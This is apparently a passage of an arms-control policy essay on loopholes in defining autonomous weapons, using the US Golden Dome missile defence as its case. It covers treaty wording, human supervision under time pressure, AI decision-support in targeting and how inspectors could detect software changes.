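The US Army plans to add AI to its existing air defences. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), it will first list what human operators do at every terminal of a fire control centre or launching station that uses IBCS, its air-defence command system. It will then work out which data those functions need. After 2027, the Army wants to have remotely operated units with advanced AI ready in case they are needed for Golden Dome.

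The American directive leaves a gap because a Patriot battery that defends a base keeps its exemption even if it receives a new algorithm. A treaty exemption for air defence, which Czechia requested in Geneva, could create the same gap for every country.

Paragraph 25 closes this gap, at least for weapons that can fire by themselves, because their status does not depend on their software. Any rules attached to the paragraph would therefore apply to the new model. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises the rules in the draft report that went into the final session. They included testing in realistic and variable conditions and a requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

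The Pentagon can reply that exempt weapons still need testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, requires the system to go through testing and evaluation again. This retesting requirement is the best answer to the loophole, provided the tests are large enough.

Tests of a new classifier may have to be very large. In 2003 Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new classifier had a lower error rate, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights in a row without a mistake, which is more than the coalition flew in the 30-day campaign. Simulated flights could make up the number, but a simulation might leave out the situation that causes the error, such as a descending jet with a faulty transponder.

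A learned model might also be safer than the rules it replaced. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a Tornado jet met them, and a model trained on real flight paths might have distinguished the jet from a missile. Examining such upgrades makes more sense than preventing them.

Existing law may already prohibit the most extreme case, a weapon whose learning changes its behaviour after activation. The ICRC argues that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because its user could not foresee what it would attack.

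### When the group of targets keeps growing

Suppose officers see 40 missiles rising from one area and authorise Golden Dome to engage "the raid". A minute later, another 60 rise from somewhere else. The officers could have counted the first 40 when they gave the order, so those missiles can fairly be called a specific group. If the network also engages the other 60, it adds them to the group because they fit a description.

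The exclusion in paragraph 25 and the semi-autonomous category in the American directive both allow this, because both depend on people having chosen a specific group. The chair's recorded understanding rules out a mere class of targets, which closes most of the gap, but that understanding is not part of the text.

According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand suggested accepting the exclusion but reading it narrowly, so that it would not exempt a weapon from other relevant safeguards. This would make the boundary matter less, although the exclusion might then have little effect. The ICRC's definition addresses the problem more directly, because it depends on whether the user can know in advance what the weapon will strike.

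The laws of war also limit how far a group can grow. Anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. The ICRC holds that people must assess every possible strike, across the whole area and period in which the weapon will be active, before they activate it. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the actual object, so nobody can complete it until the weapon has found that object.

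On the ICRC's view, a group of targets can become too large for any commander to assess in advance. On Sari's view, a larger group leaves more of the checking until after launch, when the machine may have to do it. Calling the targets a group does not make the attack lawful on either view.

A treaty could use a simpler test, under which a group is specific only if the people responsible could have counted its members when they gave the order. The weapon would also have to be able to tell those members from similar objects nearby. A Harpy loaded with the signals of five known radars would meet the first condition but might not meet the second.

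### AI upstream of the weapon

Golden Dome's command network will have no warhead. If it recommends which interceptor should attack which missile and an officer approves the plan, the ICRC would probably class it as decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. The American directive would not cover it either, unless it formed part of a weapon system.

AI is already common in this kind of software. Sari finds it at every stage of targeting, although no existing system automates the whole process. Israel's Habsora, for example, reportedly checks that a phone with a flagged number is at a particular address before it suggests a target. By definition, a person must make at least one decision between such software's output and an attack, but in some cases that person now only confirms what the computer recommends.

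Armed forces are also joining these tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an experiment that combined AI and automation services from three earlier trials, each covering a single function. Errors can accumulate when programs run in sequence. If four programs in a row are each right 95 per cent of the time, and none catches another's mistakes, the final recommendation is right only 81 per cent of the time.

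Paragraph 25 partly closes this loophole. Guetlein told the Senate that all of Golden Dome's components "can operate independently", so the military can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Under the older phrase "functionally integrated", a government could have used this independence to argue that the command network was not part of any weapon. The adopted phrase, "operating together", makes that argument harder, because a network that sends targets to an interceptor clearly operates together with it. But if an officer must approve each plan, the network and interceptor together need human intervention and fall outside the paragraph.

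There is a reasonable case for treating advisory software differently from autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a strike, while one by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. But they also warn that people who trust the software too much may approve its recommendations passively. If that happens, the two kinds of system differ less in practice, but a definition that depends on formal approval will not reflect the change.

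The law partly addresses this loophole by requiring the people who plan and decide on an attack to verify the target, whatever software they use. It does not specify how much of the underlying data they must see. Closing the loophole would take rules on AI in targeting that apply even when a person makes the final decision.

### A veto that lasts seconds

In September 2026 Guetlein said that Golden Dome's command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards "more and more automation" as a threat accelerated. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks that defending against mass attacks requires command systems that make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

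Defense One (2025) reports an industry proposal to keep people in a supervisory role but reduce the number needed for fire control from a dozen to "two men in a can". If 100 missiles attacked and officers had the 35 seconds from the boost-phase example, twelve officers sharing the work equally would each have about 4 seconds per missile. Two officers would each have 0.7 seconds, which is barely enough time to notice a symbol and too little to question it.

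The American directive leaves this loophole open because it sets no minimum time for a supervisor to step in. China's 2022 category of acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend "at any time", leaves it open too. Paragraph 25 covers a machine that fires unless someone stops it, since that machine can act without intervention. But a designer could take the same machine outside the paragraph by requiring an officer to press a button for each shot, even though an officer with 0.7 seconds per missile would have hardly more control than one who could only veto.

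Rules based on human control may not solve the problem either. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in Geneva that it understood the report's references to control and human judgement to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control.

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, argue that Guetlein's sliding scale does not specify who decides when to move along it. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, and an enemy might learn how to provoke that decision. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the programme's awards for work on the rules that connect sensors to weapons and found none. The programme keeps many details secret, so someone may still be doing this work.

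They recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, whose radars can trigger a public warning within seconds without human involvement. The comparison is limited because a false siren sends people to shelters, whereas a false interception could destroy a crewed space launch, which, like a missile launch, begins with a rocket burning its motors.

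Requiring careful approval of every shot would have drawbacks too. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and the base fired no interceptor.

A better rule would judge supervision by workload, comparing the total time the decisions require with the total time the supervisors have. If a fair judgement takes 10 seconds per missile, 100 missiles require 1,000 seconds of attention, but two officers with 35 seconds each can supply only 70. A treaty could classify a system that fails this test as autonomous even if it has an approval button. The human decision that matters would then be the earlier one to switch on automatic fire, and the rules could specify who may do that, for how long and against what.

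### A defence that becomes an attack

A system labelled defensive can also have offensive uses. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reported in August 2026 that Golden Dome's command system could be used by American forces overseas. There it might direct interceptors that protect troops, or pass an enemy launcher's position to an aircraft that could bomb it. An interceptor in orbit that can hit an accelerating missile might also be able to hit a satellite, which follows a far more predictable path.

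A treaty exemption for air defence would leave this loophole open unless it covered only systems with no other use. The American exemption for local defence is much narrower. Destroying missiles over another country would be hard to describe as local defence, so an orbiting interceptor with an automatic mode would probably need the senior review, although the deputy secretary could waive that requirement.

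Paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, so the label makes no difference. Any interceptor that could destroy a crewed space launch can cause loss of life, so it would be covered if it could fire without human intervention. The ICRC also points out that the laws of war define attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". The rules that protect civilians also apply to defensive shots.

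Limiting a weapon's targets would be more useful than labelling the weapon. Earlier drafts of the UN text restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, but this limit was gone by the final session, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. Under the limit, an interceptor could still destroy a missile autonomously, but not a commercial satellite carrying military messages, because the satellite is a military objective only through its use. The limit would still allow offensive attacks on tanks or warships, so it would do more to protect civilians than to prevent a defensive weapon from being used offensively.

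### Comparing the remedies

A broad scope with graded rules, which the ICRC and Norway favour, does the most to keep weapons from escaping regulation, because no weapon can avoid every rule by falling outside the definition. The main difficulty is still that it requires trust from governments that rely on automatic defences.

Some governments doubt that they need a definition. In a submission to the UN, the United States said that a working definition was unnecessary because the laws of war apply to any weapon. It also acknowledged that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion had led governments to expect different outcomes. Existing law still covers weapons that escape a definition, but it does not set a schedule of tests or limit search time.

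A list of exempt systems would give governments certainty. It could name the defences in service on a particular day and leave everything newer to the general rules. But a weapon's name does not reliably indicate what it does. The name Tomahawk has been used both for missiles that fly to a stored aim point and for one that searched the sea for ships. The list would therefore have to specify the software version, permitted targets and place of use, and even a security update might then require an amendment. Countries without such defences would also complain that the list favoured those that had automated first.

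Reviews triggered by upgrades deal directly with learned models. The American version has a weak trigger, because the Pentagon decides for itself which changes are substantial. A measurable trigger would be harder to avoid. For example, engineers could run the old and new software on the same recorded radar tracks, and a review would follow if their outputs differed on more than one track in a thousand. Reviewers would have to keep some of the tracks secret so that engineers couldn't tune the software to pass.

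The remaining option is to regulate AI used in targeting, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. It is the only one of the four that could cover a warning network or the software in Perimeter, although the nuclear powers would resist it. Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways governments could handle decision-support software: add it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of these, and recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process.

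Adding the subject to the Geneva talks would draw on years of work on human control, but it could reopen a text that took three years to agree. A separate process therefore looks better, as long as it is not used as an excuse to delay rules on the weapons themselves. For those weapons, the best combination is probably a broad scope with graded rules and a measurable trigger for new reviews. A list of exempt systems would help only if it were short and had an expiry date.

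### How an inspector could detect a software change

All these remedies depend on knowing what software a weapon runs. Inspectors could start with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code. An inspector could record the code on one visit and check that it still matches on the next, without seeing the program. This would largely meet Türkiye's concern, also recorded in Geneva, that the UN report should not require states to share source code or training data.

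The method works only if the code comes from the software the weapon is actually running, but a dishonest owner could display the old code or load a new program after the inspectors had left. Tamper-resistant hardware would make cheating harder, but both sides would have to trust whoever built it. A changed code also does not show what changed, so inspectors could not tell a security update from a new automatic mode.

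Inspectors could test behaviour instead, by feeding the weapon's computer simulated targets and comparing its responses with earlier ones. If an update altered one response in 100, a set of 300 random tests would reveal it about 95 per cent of the time. If it altered only one in a million, the same tests would have a 0.03 per cent chance of revealing it. They would almost certainly miss a hidden wartime mode that starts only after a special command.

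Records of past engagements could expose weak supervision. If a log shows that officers approved 100 shots in a row, each within half a second, nobody was seriously assessing them. Governments would be reluctant to give such logs to a rival, because the logs would also reveal how the defence works. Governments might let a neutral body examine the logs after an accident, or at least require their own armed forces to keep them.

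A defence ministry can use all of these methods within its own country and order its staff to cooperate. A treaty between rivals would have to rely more on things that software cannot change and an inspector can check, such as the number of interceptors or the size of a fuel tank. A loitering munition with fuel for 20 minutes cannot search for hours, whatever program its owner loads. But an inspector could not tell from such measurements whether a Phalanx or a Patriot had received a new AI model.
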